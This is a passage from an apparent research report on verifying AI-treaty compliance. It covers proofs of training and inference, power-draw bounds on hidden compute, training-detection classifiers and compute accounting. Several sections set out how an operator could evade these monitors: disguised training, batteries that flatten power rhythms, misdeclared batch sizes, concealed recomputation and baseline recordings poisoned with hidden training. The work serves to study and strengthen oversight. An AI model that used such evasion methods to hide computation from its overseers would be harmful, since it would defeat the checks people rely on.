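Proofs of training began with very simple models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 protocol by Garg and colleagues as the first practical one. That protocol handles only logistic regression, a basic statistical method, and in *zkLLMPoT*'s comparison it produced a 350-megabyte proof for a model with about 1,000 weights.

Two newer systems work with language models but use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. Xia and colleagues measured one of these systems, VeriLoRA. The other, described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), combines the proofs of all steps into a final proof of 4.1 megabytes.

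| System | What it trains | Weights in the model | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 minutes, plus an hour for commitments | 30 seconds |
| Kaizen | Image-recognition network | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | 0.13 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Adapter for a language model | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step | 0.18 seconds for the whole run |
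| VeriLoRA | Adapter for a language model | 3–13 billion | 2–4 minutes per step | 14–31% of the proving time |

The times come from different machines and tasks, so they don't show which system is faster. For instance, *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) needs less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with ten million weights, about as many as in the Kaizen test. But the networks differ, and Kaizen's time includes combining each proof with the earlier ones.

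Proving training is much slower than the training itself. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove a step on 16 pictures that a GPU completes in well under a second. Xia and colleagues say that proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving every step of the example treaty's month-long run would occupy ten million chips for a month, whereas 300 reruns would need 300 chips. The proof may need even more chips than that, because a full training run changes all the weights and not just an adapter.

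Much of the overhead comes from the arithmetic. AI chips are fast because they multiply 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, but proof systems use numbers of 31 to about 256 bits, and most of these systems don't use the chips' fastest circuits. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. For one LoRA step of a model with seven billion weights, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and it fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it processes one layer at a time.

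Special hardware could speed up these proofs, but Xia and colleagues found that speeding up one cryptographic operation often just makes another the bottleneck. They reviewed 20 representative accelerators and found reported tests on machine learning for only three.

### Sampled proofs for customers' answers

Proofs are already more useful for checking how a model answers customers than for checking training, because the Verifier can check only a sample of the answers. A system called zkLLM takes 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. One pass over a complete conversation is enough to check the answer in it. One GPU can make about 108 proofs a day, and 100 GPUs nearly 11,000.

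Suppose the Verifier picks 11,000 of the day's conversations at random and the Prover supplies a valid proof for each. The Verifier can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of the day's conversations were false, because the sampling formula gives at least a 95 per cent chance of a failure if the share were larger. The proofs would use 0.05 per cent of the capacity of a data centre with 200,000 chips.

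This result is weaker for larger models. Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes only 8.3 times as long for a model with 13 billion weights as for one with 125 million, although the larger model has 104 times as many weights. If proving time kept rising at that rate, the 100 GPUs could make about 1,300 proofs a day for a model with 1.3 trillion weights, enough to rule out a false share above 0.23 per cent. If proving time instead grew in proportion to the number of weights, they could make only 108 proofs a day, enough to rule out a false share above 2.7 per cent.

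Proofs may also get faster. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's claim that its system, Attestable, proves 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. That is about 20 times as fast per token as zkLLM, which ran on an older chip. The claim comes from a blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

### Why training is harder to sample

The same arithmetic does not carry over to training, because each training step builds on the ones before it. Conversations are mostly independent, so a few false ones in 10,000 make little difference to the rest. But in a training run of 100,000 steps, 0.028 per cent is 28 steps, and a Prover needs to falsify only one of them to splice in another model.

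A training step is also much larger than a conversation. In the example run, one step processes about 17 million tokens, or 8,300 passes of 2,048 tokens. It also has to work backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. At zkLLM's speed, proving one step would take about 230 days on a single GPU, even if the model had only 13 billion weights. This figure is rough because some of the proving work does not grow with the amount of text. At that rate, 100 GPUs would produce about one proof every two days instead of 11,000 a day.

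Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the training out of the proof. The trainer commits to its finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the weights are fixed first, the trainer cannot tune the model to the test. Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They calculated these times by adding up separate measurements of the main operations on artificial data, not by running complete proofs of real models.

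Such a proof could help enforce a treaty that limits what models can do, but it doesn't show how the weights were produced. A model trained with ten times the permitted computation could pass as easily as a compliant one, so the method cannot replace a rerun for subgoal 1A, which is to verify that the Prover described its training accurately.

### Proving a few pieces of a large run

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) accept in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proving an entire run is impractical. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that it would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training. They attribute most of this computation to trying to prove everything, and propose recording the run in detail with commitments and proving only the parts that an auditor selects. Their plan is for the initial training of models that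 use all their weights for every token, and it exists only as a design.

The commitments are Merkle trees. The Prover hashes each piece of a large file, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, the root, remains. It can later show that one number among a billion belongs to the file by supplying about 30 hashes. The scheme works as follows:

1. Before training, the Prover publishes a hash that fixes the dataset, the starting weights and a detailed specification of a training step. The specification stays private, so the auditor does not learn the model's design.
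2. The auditor picks random items from the dataset. The Prover trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the specification.
3. During the run, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. Network taps independently hash the traffic between servers.
4. The auditor later selects a step and a part of the calculation. The Prover repeats that part on its own chips and feeds the values into a program that produces the proof.
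5. The program confirms that the values match the earlier roots and recalculates a random sample of them.

The last step saves the most work because the program checks only 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each matrix product. If 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, the checks would miss them all with probability 0.99^4,605, or about one in 10^20. Freivalds' algorithm would take less computation, but it adds the numbers in a different order from the chip, so rounding can make it reject a correct result. The design reproduces the chip's rounding, while earlier systems prove a whole-number version of the model.

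Each proof also carries a running total of operations and fails if the total exceeds a limit declared at the start. To exceed the treaty's limit, a Prover would have to hide some of the work. If it trained for more steps than it declared, the taps would count too many exchanges between servers. If it trained on twice the declared data, half of the steps would use undeclared text, and seven random checks would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

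Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Proving a full step would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours, and proving a single operation about 20 seconds. They suggest ten proofs of full steps and about 10,600 smaller ones over a run of 100,000 steps. The proofs would cost about $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. The changes to the training itself would cost another 2 to 10 per cent.

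### Testing the estimate

The proofs still take far more computation than the training they cover. The seven-hour figure is for a batch of 2,048 tokens, which an H100 could train on in about 12 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. The proof would take about 7,200 GPU-hours, roughly two million times as long, even though it recalculates only a sample. Total computation stays low because the auditor asks for so few proofs.

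Real steps are also larger. Meta's run processed about 16 million tokens per step, and each entry of a gradient is a sum over all of them. If the program checked the same number of entries for a batch of that size, a full-step proof would take roughly 200 times the estimate. The auditor could also sample within the batch, but that would add to the chance of missing something.

The estimate assumes that each GPU can prove a million constraints a second, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. It also assumes that doubling the number of GPUs halves the proving time. In *zkComposer*, Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026) report that adding processor threads does little to shorten proving time in existing proof systems for machine learning. The proposed design would split each proof into many independent pieces, which should help, but nobody has measured how much.

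The Prover must also be able to repeat any step bit for bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed training by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a model with seven billion weights spread over eight H100s. Large runs often also divide each layer among the chips in a server, which then have to exchange data. The available settings for making these exchanges repeatable reduced network speed by 64 to 89 per cent, so the design needs new communication software.

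Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 undetected hardware faults over a run of this size, even if the Prover is honest. An auditor who encounters one would see a failed proof, and a dishonest Prover could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware faults.

Sampling can also miss changes. A change to fewer than 1 per cent of the entries in a matrix could escape detection, and catching changes to 0.1 per cent with the same assurance takes ten times as many checks. More seriously, the proofs verify that one set of weights led to the next only at the steps the auditor selects. Ten full-step proofs in a run of 100,000 steps have a 0.01 per cent chance of including a particular false step, and most of the smaller proofs cover only one operation or layer. The auditor would still need a way to find suspicious steps without much computation.

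The network taps are meant to stop a Prover from inventing consistent records of training that never happened. But they do not capture traffic inside a server, and there is no standard way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in the calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list both among 13 open problems. The one they consider riskiest is proving the backward pass in a way that reproduces a GPU's own arithmetic. Nobody has demonstrated this for a language model with even a million weights. Kaizen proved backward passes for ten million weights, but for an image network and in whole-number arithmetic.

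Other open problems include mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs that span several data centres, all of which matter for current models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept is possible in about 36 months if several of these problems are solved at the same time. They acknowledge that a fundamental obstacle to proving the backward pass would force a redesign.

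### Work outside the proof

Even a complete proof of training with little computing overhead would cover only the computation that the Prover declared. Like a rerun, it would serve subgoal 1A but not 2A, the search for undeclared work on known chips, which needs other evidence. The taps in Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design could supply some of that evidence, but only if an undeclared run sends traffic between servers.

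A proof can also confirm a calculation that served no purpose. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that a proof of inference can be valid even when the model did less real work than its declared size suggests. A Verifier that used proofs to account for a data centre's capacity could therefore credit the Prover with more computation than its chips had performed, and the Prover could use the remaining capacity for undeclared work.

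## What does power use reveal about undeclared computation?

Power use can help reveal undeclared work because every operation on a chip uses energy. Inspectors can measure it by clamping their own meter around a supply cable, without relying on the Prover's hardware or software. Baker and colleagues propose using such meters to estimate how much computation the chips did in total, then comparing that with how much the declared work needed, as confirmed by reruns. A gap between the two calls for an investigation.

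Researchers have tested power monitoring on single chips and small servers, and have simulated it for a whole data centre. The results suggest that power readings are a poor measure of how much computation took place, but may be a fairly good way to recognise training.

### The energy cost of an operation

Chips compute by switching circuits on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a small electrical capacitance. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham write the energy of one operation as

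*r* = *α* × (*C*/*N*) × *V*²

*C* is the capacitance of the circuits, *α* is the share of that capacitance that switches per clock tick, *N* is the number of operations completed per tick, and *V* is the supply voltage. The Prover can influence all of these, and an external power meter cannot measure any of them separately. Clock speed does not appear in the formula because a faster clock raises the switching power and the number of operations per second in the same proportion, but it still has an indirect effect because chips need a higher voltage to run faster.

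The researchers measured how much energy per operation varies on an Nvidia A100, an AI chip older than the H100. They multiplied matrices in five number formats, with two memory arrangements and six kinds of data.

| What the Prover can change | Most expensive setting compared with cheapest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5 times |
| Data values (zeros switch few circuits) | 1.9 times |
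| Where in memory the data sit | 1.04 times |
| Supply voltage | About 1.5 times (an estimate, not a measurement) |

Of the combinations studied, 8-bit arithmetic on zeros used the least energy, at 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and 32-bit arithmetic used the most, at 19.5 picojoules. A chip drawing 250 watts could therefore be doing as few as 13 trillion operations a second or as many as 320 trillion. The researchers expect memory to matter more in work that moves more data per operation than matrix multiplication does.

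### A limit on hidden work

A meter still rules some things out, because the Prover cannot hide an unlimited amount of work in a limited amount of energy. Suppose that during some period a chip does *D* declared operations, at an average cost of *r* each, and *H* hidden ones, at an average cost of *q*. The meter records the total energy

*E* = *rD* + *qH* + *E*₀

where *E*₀ is the overhead, meaning the energy that the chip would use without computing anything. The Verifier knows *D* from the declaration. It knows *r* and *E*₀ only within a range, so it can raise an alarm only if the total is higher than any honest run could explain:

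*E* > *r*ₘₐₓ*D* + *E*₀,ₘₐₓ

The Prover can hide the most if the declared work and the overhead actually use as little energy as possible. The Verifier has to allow for the expensive case, and the Prover can spend the difference on hidden operations:

*H* ≤ [(*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ)*D* + (*E*₀,ₘₐₓ − *E*₀,ₘᵢₙ)] ÷ *q*ₘᵢₙ

To compare chips and periods of different sizes, the researchers divide everything by *M*, the most operations the chip could have done in the declared number format. They call *D*/*M* the declared utilisation, *h*. The energy limit then becomes *s*·*h* + *b*, with

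*s* = (*r*ₘₐₓ − *r*ₘᵢₙ) ÷ *q*ₘᵢₙ

*b* = (*E*₀,ₘₐₓ − *E*₀,ₘᵢₙ) ÷ (*q*ₘᵢₙ*M*)

Hidden work also takes time. The declared work occupies at least a share *h* of the period, which leaves at most 1 − *h*. If the chip is *γ* times as fast in the hidden format as in the declared one, the hidden work cannot exceed (1 − *h*)·*γ*. Both limits apply, so the hidden-compute bound is the smaller of the two:

*β*(*h*) = min[*s*·*h* + *b*, (1 − *h*)·*γ*]

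*β* is the most undeclared computation that the power reading cannot exclude, as a share of the chip's capacity in the declared format. It can exceed 1 if the undeclared computation uses a faster format. Declaring more work lets the Prover pass off more energy as used by that work, but leaves less time for undeclared computation. *β* is therefore highest where the energy and time limits are equal, at *h* = (*γ* − *b*)/(*s* + *γ*).

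### What the A100 measurements imply

The researchers assume that other checks have confirmed the number format of the declared work, here 16-bit. They then use five figures:

- Declared work costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the data.
- Hidden work costs at least 0.51 picojoules per operation. This is the extra energy for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros.
- The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 watts. Idle readings ran from 63 watts on a cold chip to 96 watts just after heavy work, and the researchers added 5 per cent at each end for meter error.
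- The chip can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second.
- It can do twice as many 8-bit operations, so *γ* is 2.

This gives *s* = (2.19 − 1.10)/0.51, or about 2.14. Dividing the 41.2 watts by 159 watts (0.51 picojoules times 312 trillion operations a second) gives a *b* of about 0.26. The two limits meet at a declared utilisation of 0.42, where *β* is 1.16.

In one second at that utilisation, the chip does 131 trillion declared operations. An honest run could use 287 joules for these operations, but the Prover might need only 144. Adding the 41 joules of uncertain overhead would leave the Prover about 184 joules for hidden work, enough for 361 trillion operations. The chip can just fit these into the remaining 58 per cent of the second. The meter reading therefore cannot rule out nearly three times as much hidden work as declared work.

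These assumptions favour the Prover. Arithmetic on zeros produces nothing useful, and the researchers don't consider 8-bit integers a viable way to train a frontier model from scratch. If the hidden work also has to use 16-bit numbers, *β* falls to 0.66. The formula also assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all use their minimum power in the same run, which may be impossible.

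An experiment on a second A100 showed that undeclared work can fill much of the gap. With declared utilisation at 22 per cent, the researchers ran undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without exceeding the alarm level. The formula allows 0.72 at that utilisation. The worst case for this kind of chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Both values are far too high for the example treaty. Ten thousand H100s have a theoretical capacity of about 3.2 × 10^26 operations a year, so a secret run of 10^25 operations would use only about 3 per cent of it. If the A100 results carried over, even a *β* of 0.41 would leave room for 13 such runs.

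### Narrowing the bound with other checks

Additional checks and assumptions can lower *β*. The table shows their cumulative effect. Its last column is based on the assumptions that the A100 values hold for the ten thousand H100s and that the treaty counts 8-bit operations the same as any others.

| What the Verifier checks or assumes | What changes in the formula | Highest *β* | Hidden work possible in a year, as a multiple of the treaty's limit |
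|---|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | Starting values | 1.16 | 37 |
| The cost of the declared work, by rerunning it | Uncertainty falls from 1.09 to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 | 11 |
| Hidden work costs as much as one of two tested transformer blocks | Minimum cost rises from 0.51 to 2.53 picojoules | 0.071 | 2.2 |
| The chip was never in its cold idle state | Uncertain overhead falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 | 1.9 |

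A rerun shows which data the chip processed, and the Verifier can measure on its own machine how much energy processing that data takes. The 0.05 picojoules allow for differences between that machine and the Prover's. Measurements on four A100s of the same model differed by no more than 2 to 3 per cent, but nobody has measured the difference between other pairs of machines. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, *β* would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

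The transformer blocks are stacks of the kind of layers that make up language models. The researchers built theirs from one layer of a trained model with 6.9 billion weights and fed it real text. An operation in this useful work used about five times as much energy as one on zeros. The resulting value of 0.071 holds only if the hidden work resembles one of the two tested configurations or uses at least as much energy per operation. Other useful computations might use less.

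The last row excludes readings from a cold chip, because a chip that computes throughout the period cannot be cold. Most of the remaining 0.059 still comes from the overhead. Measuring the overhead directly with a trusted sensor would reduce *β* to 0.030, which is slightly too small to hide one run at the treaty's limit.

For all the values below 1.16 in the table, the Verifier must also know the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method can observe today. The Verifier has to measure the declared work at the voltage the Prover used, which it can infer from the clock speed. Otherwise, the energy used by the declared work remains uncertain by a factor of about 1.5, and even a perfect rerun leaves *β* at around 1. The chip could report its own clock speed, but the Verifier would then have to trust the chip. The other two possibilities are a rule that fixes the clock speed throughout the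 facility and an antenna that detects it from outside.

These measurements fall short of an inspection in several other ways. They all come from one GPU model in one cluster. The researchers read the energy from a counter on the chip. An inspector's meter on the supply cable would also record cooling and losses in power conversion, making the overhead less certain. The researchers could not control the clock, so they did not measure the full range of energy use possible for a Prover that can control it. They also give no bound for a whole facility, where the Prover can choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips.

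The formula uses only the total energy. A detailed record of how the power rises and falls might tighten the bound, because real chips can't change their power draw arbitrarily. It can also help determine whether the chips were training a model or serving one.

### Recognising training on a single chip

For most of the year, the operator of the data centre in the example claims to be serving customers. The Verifier could expose a secret training run during those months without counting operations, because training looks different from inference in several ways. Computing the gradient roughly triples the computation per token. Each step also ends with an optimiser update, which mostly moves data in memory and causes a short dip in power.

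Researchers had trained software to distinguish workloads before anyone proposed using such software to verify treaties. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) reports that a classifier could tell apart AI workloads with ten different model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. It reports similar accuracy for classifiers of other scientific computing, including some that used only power draw. The people running those workloads were not trying to disguise them.

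Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how well a classifier detects disguised training. The classifier takes nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, and combines the votes of 400 decision trees to judge whether the chip is training. On 1,404 runs across nine types of GPU, it was right 98.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then invented 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the classifier to recognise them.

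The classifier recognised every disguise it had been trained on. To simulate a Prover using a new kind of disguise, Rahman and Tajdari left one family of disguises out of the training data at a time and tested the classifier on it. Its accuracy then averaged 92 per cent, but it detected only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest cases, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguises that involved several GPUs in one server.

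The classifier mistook other work for training about 3 per cent of the time. If that rate applied to every 30-second reading, ten thousand chips serving customers would cause about 880,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more hidden training. A treaty Prover could also falsify the readings, because its own software collects them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore condition their conclusions on tamper-resistant hardware and signed readings.

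An external sensor avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a coil around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

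They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When they left each disguise out of the classifier's training in turn, the classifier still detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It detected the fourth, which mixes inference with updates to a small adapter, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule that looks for the dip in power during the optimiser update raised that to at least 98 per cent. The disguises reduced the Prover's training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

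Classifiers like these may not work as well on unfamiliar workloads. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to his own recordings of an H200. The version that learned from disguised examples labelled all prompt processing, an ordinary part of serving customers, as training. The other version rarely made that mistake, but it completely missed one hidden training run.

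### Recording only the permitted work

Kimpson proposes that the Verifier record the current the Prover's chip draws during each kind of declared work, and later flag anything that looks different. The Verifier then does not need to anticipate every way the Prover might disguise undeclared work, and its recordings come from the same chip it will monitor.

He tested this on 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, running a small language model with 168 million weights. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. Over a test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, typically within three seconds.

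The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. The result is therefore consistent with up to six false alarms an hour on a busy chip, or about 60,000 an hour across ten thousand chips. Recordings also go out of date. When Kimpson used short recordings from a single day, the method flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. He recommends recording over several sessions.

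The method fails if the original recordings are wrong. If they omit a kind of declared work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, so inspectors know that something is missing. It is more dangerous if the Prover secretly trains a model during the recordings. In one test, the alarm level was set using half an hour of recordings, and including about 90 seconds of training in them was enough for one hidden run to go completely undetected. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work and still detected ordinary training, so a simple equipment test would not have exposed the problem.

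Inspectors would have to witness the power recordings and later test the monitor with hidden training that closely resembles the declared work. They would also have to record every kind of work that the data centre declares. Kimpson did not study how the amount of recording grows for an operator with many models. An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent calculation or a mistake.

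### A rhythm in the building's power supply

Putting a sensor on each of ten thousand chips would be expensive, and every sensor would need protection from tampering. A few meters on the building's power supply would be easier to protect. When thousands of chips train a model together, they draw high power while computing and less while exchanging gradients. This cycle repeats about once a second and makes the power draw of the whole site rise and fall.

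Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data. A real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested, so a search for one fixed frequency soon fails. Their detector uses a technique from sonar for following a signal that drifts. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices and calculates how strongly each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out in each slice. It then looks for the path through the slices with the highest score:

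score = (total contrast along the path − total change in frequency) ÷ number of slices

Contrast is the logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the typical strength in that time slice. The detector counts changes in frequency in steps of 1/16 Hz. Training produces a strong frequency that changes slowly, so one path can follow it and score highly. Inference produces fluctuations at many frequencies, and no slowly changing path can stay on the strongest ones for long.

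The detector found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes and raised false alarms in 1 per cent of innocent cases. It needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine evidence from many windows, much as in the monitoring of model answers described earlier. This reduced false alarms to three in 2,000 simulated innocent days.

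Of eight ways tested to hide the rhythm, only large variations in the amount of work per training step had much effect. The most effective version hid 73 per cent of the five-minute windows from the detector, but after a day the detector had still flagged 87 per cent of the runs that used it. Irregular steps also make training less efficient. In tests with a model of 30 million weights, the most effective version needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Another version needed 267 per cent more, and within six hours the detector had caught every run that used it. The increase might be different for a large model.

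The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because nobody has tried the detector on a real data centre. The simulated training follows published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real power records. Some legitimate work, such as processing large batches of stored requests, also draws power in a regular rhythm. If the treaty allows small training runs, the detector would find those too, and it could not measure their size.

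The simplest countermeasure may be a large battery between the chips and the meter. The battery could charge and discharge in time with the training, flattening the power draw at the meter. Operators may install such equipment anyway, because strong fluctuations cause problems for the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this countermeasure, but they suggest putting a second meter on the chips' side of the battery, or on the battery itself, because its current would rise and fall with the training.

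The detector also assumes that the chips work in step. If groups of chips exchanged updates only rarely, as in DiLoCo, the separate rhythms in their power use could blur together. Reinforcement learning is a problem for all of these classifiers because most of its work is inference, and even a perfect classifier would label it that way.

### Magnetic fields, radio waves and heat

Sensors can also measure a chip's magnetic field, radio waves and heat without touching a cable. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2022 experiment that recovered the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp report that other researchers have used magnetic leakage to detect hidden cryptocurrency mining on GPUs. Experiments with power and temperature readings have revealed details of language models. But nobody has worked out how much computation a Prover could still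 hide from these measurements by disguising it.

For a treaty, clock speed may be the most useful thing an antenna could measure. A circuit emits radio waves at its switching frequency, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* suggests that a receiver beside the rack might pick them up. Knowing the clock speed would supply the information missing from the lower values of *β*. This is untested, and the shielding and jamming that keep a Prover from sending data out by radio would also interfere with the receiver unless it sat inside the enclosure.

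If a magnetic sensor can reveal a model's structure, inspectors could use it to spy, so the Prover has its own reason to object to sensitive instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 measurements. That still left about 39,000 measurements a second, far more than the 1,000 that Harack and colleagues consider enough to reveal a GPU's data. A building meter that takes two readings a second would reveal much less. Recordings from faster sensors would probably have to stay in a sealed device that reports only whether it found something suspicious.

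## Could undeclared work fit into leftover memory and time?

Undeclared work needs time on the chips and space in their memory, so the Verifier can check whether the declared work left enough time or memory for it. Compute accounting compares the time the declared work needed with the time the chips were running. Memory wiping periodically fills every chip's memory with random data, which destroys any secret model stored there. Compute accounting for treaties is still only a proposal, while one engineering firm has tested parts of memory wiping on a few machines.

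### Adding up the declared work

In compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, the operator argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. The simplest version that Baker and colleagues propose counts the hours each chip was active, for instance with an electricity meter on each server. Reruns confirm the declared operations, and the Verifier converts these into hours:

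explained chip-hours = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak performance that it achieves on useful work. It stays below 100 per cent because chips often wait for data. The Verifier has to assume the best utilisation anyone could achieve, because a Prover that works more efficiently than assumed will finish its declared work early and can use the spare hours for undeclared work.

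The ten thousand H100s in the example treaty could in theory do about 3.2 × 10^26 operations a year. Suppose reruns confirm 1.3 × 10^26 operations of declared training, which is 40 per cent of that. If 40 per cent is the best achievable utilisation, the declared training would have taken the whole year. If 50 per cent is achievable, the Prover could have finished it in 80 per cent of the year and used the remaining 73 days to do another 3.2 × 10^25 operations, enough for three secret runs at the treaty's limit. The Verifier would have to know the achievable utilisation to within about three percentage points to rule out even one such run.

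The same ten points leave more time unexplained when the declared work is less efficient.

| Utilisation if the declared work took all year | Best achievable utilisation | Unexplained time | Secret training possible at 50% utilisation, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 73 days | 3.2 |
| 20% | 30% | 122 days | 5.3 |
| 10% | 20% | 183 days | 7.9 |

The Prover can also use the spare time to run undeclared work in a faster number format. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, an A100 peaks at 19.5 trillion operations a second in 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in 16-bit. An hour saved on 32-bit work is therefore enough for 16 times as many 16-bit operations.

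### What could the chips have achieved?

Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The Verifier could start from published figures for similar work, then refine them with a model of how the chip spends its time. A research note called *notes on software based compute usage verification* gives the basic formula for matrix multiplication:

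time ≈ max(operations ÷ peak rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory. To produce one token with a model of 70 billion weights, at one byte each, it has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 22 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes only 0.14 milliseconds, so utilisation is about 0.6 per cent. If the chip serves 64 customers together, it reads the weights once for all of them, and utilisation rises to about 40 per cent. (This leaves out the separate working data that the chip has to read for each customer.)

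A Prover could serve customers in batches of 64 but declare that it served them one at a time, which would account for 64 times as many hours as it used. A rerun could sometimes expose this, because the batch size affects how the chip rounds its results. But the deterministic kernels that make reruns easier also remove this evidence, because they make the rounding the same at every batch size.

The Verifier could instead assume that the Prover always used the most efficient batch size. Honest operators who use small batches to answer quickly could not then account for all their hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier help these operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps in return for payment, since the operators would save on electricity. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology to a rival, but note that the possible gain is limited because training commonly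 reaches about 50 per cent efficiency already.

Even a chip's stated peak rate may be wrong, because the maker could understate it to help its own government. To check the rate, inspectors could compare the chip with one they already know, or strip it down layer by layer and scan its circuits.

### Operations done twice

A second version of the method estimates the total number of operations from power readings or other sensors, with the uncertainty described in the previous section. It must also account for operations that chips deliberately repeat. During training, a chip computes intermediate results in the forward pass through the model and needs them again to calculate the gradient. To save memory, it often discards them and recomputes them later.

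Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish model operations, which count each calculation once, from hardware operations, which include the repeats. The forward pass takes about a third of the model operations in a training step, so a chip that repeats all of it does four units of work for every three the model requires. A Prover with enough memory could store the results, claim that it recomputed them, and do one unit of secret work instead. With 1.3 × 10^26 declared operations, it could hide about 4 × 10^25 more. Rerunning the training would not reveal this, because a recomputed result is identical to a stored one.

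The Verifier could refuse to count repeated operations, but honest training would then have to avoid them, which would make it substantially less efficient. This rule is better suited to serving customers, which normally involves no such repetition. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem and note that limits on network speed avoid it, because they prevent a pod from joining large runs however many spare operations it has.

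One sensor reading can also fit several workloads. Baker and colleagues give roughly this example. A reading could mean 100 operations of serving or 200 of training on one server, and 200 of serving or 100 of training on another. The Prover declares 100 operations of serving on the first server and 100 of training on the second, but actually does the reverse. It gets twice as much done as it declared, and both declarations match the readings. To prevent this, the Verifier could reject any declaration in which swapping the jobs would have achieved much more.

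A Prover can also declare more computation than it performed. It might report the same job several times, include calculations in its code that it never ran, or serve a model whose answers it can predict with less computation than running it would take. The Verifier can look for duplicates and ask for intermediate results as well as final answers. Baker and colleagues consider calculations that were never run the hardest of these to detect.

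Hardware that logs operations as they happen would make most of this estimation unnecessary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a guarantee processor, like the one in Ansari's account of FlexHEG, that receives a declaration of each operation and recomputes random parts of the results. Recomputation would be difficult if the results depended on internal chip settings that the guarantee processor could not see or trust.

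### Timing a reply from memory

Between periods of secret training, the Prover has to store the model somewhere. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 10 terabytes, including the optimiser's state. The ten thousand H100s have 800 terabytes of fast memory, so the secret model would occupy just over 1 per cent of it.

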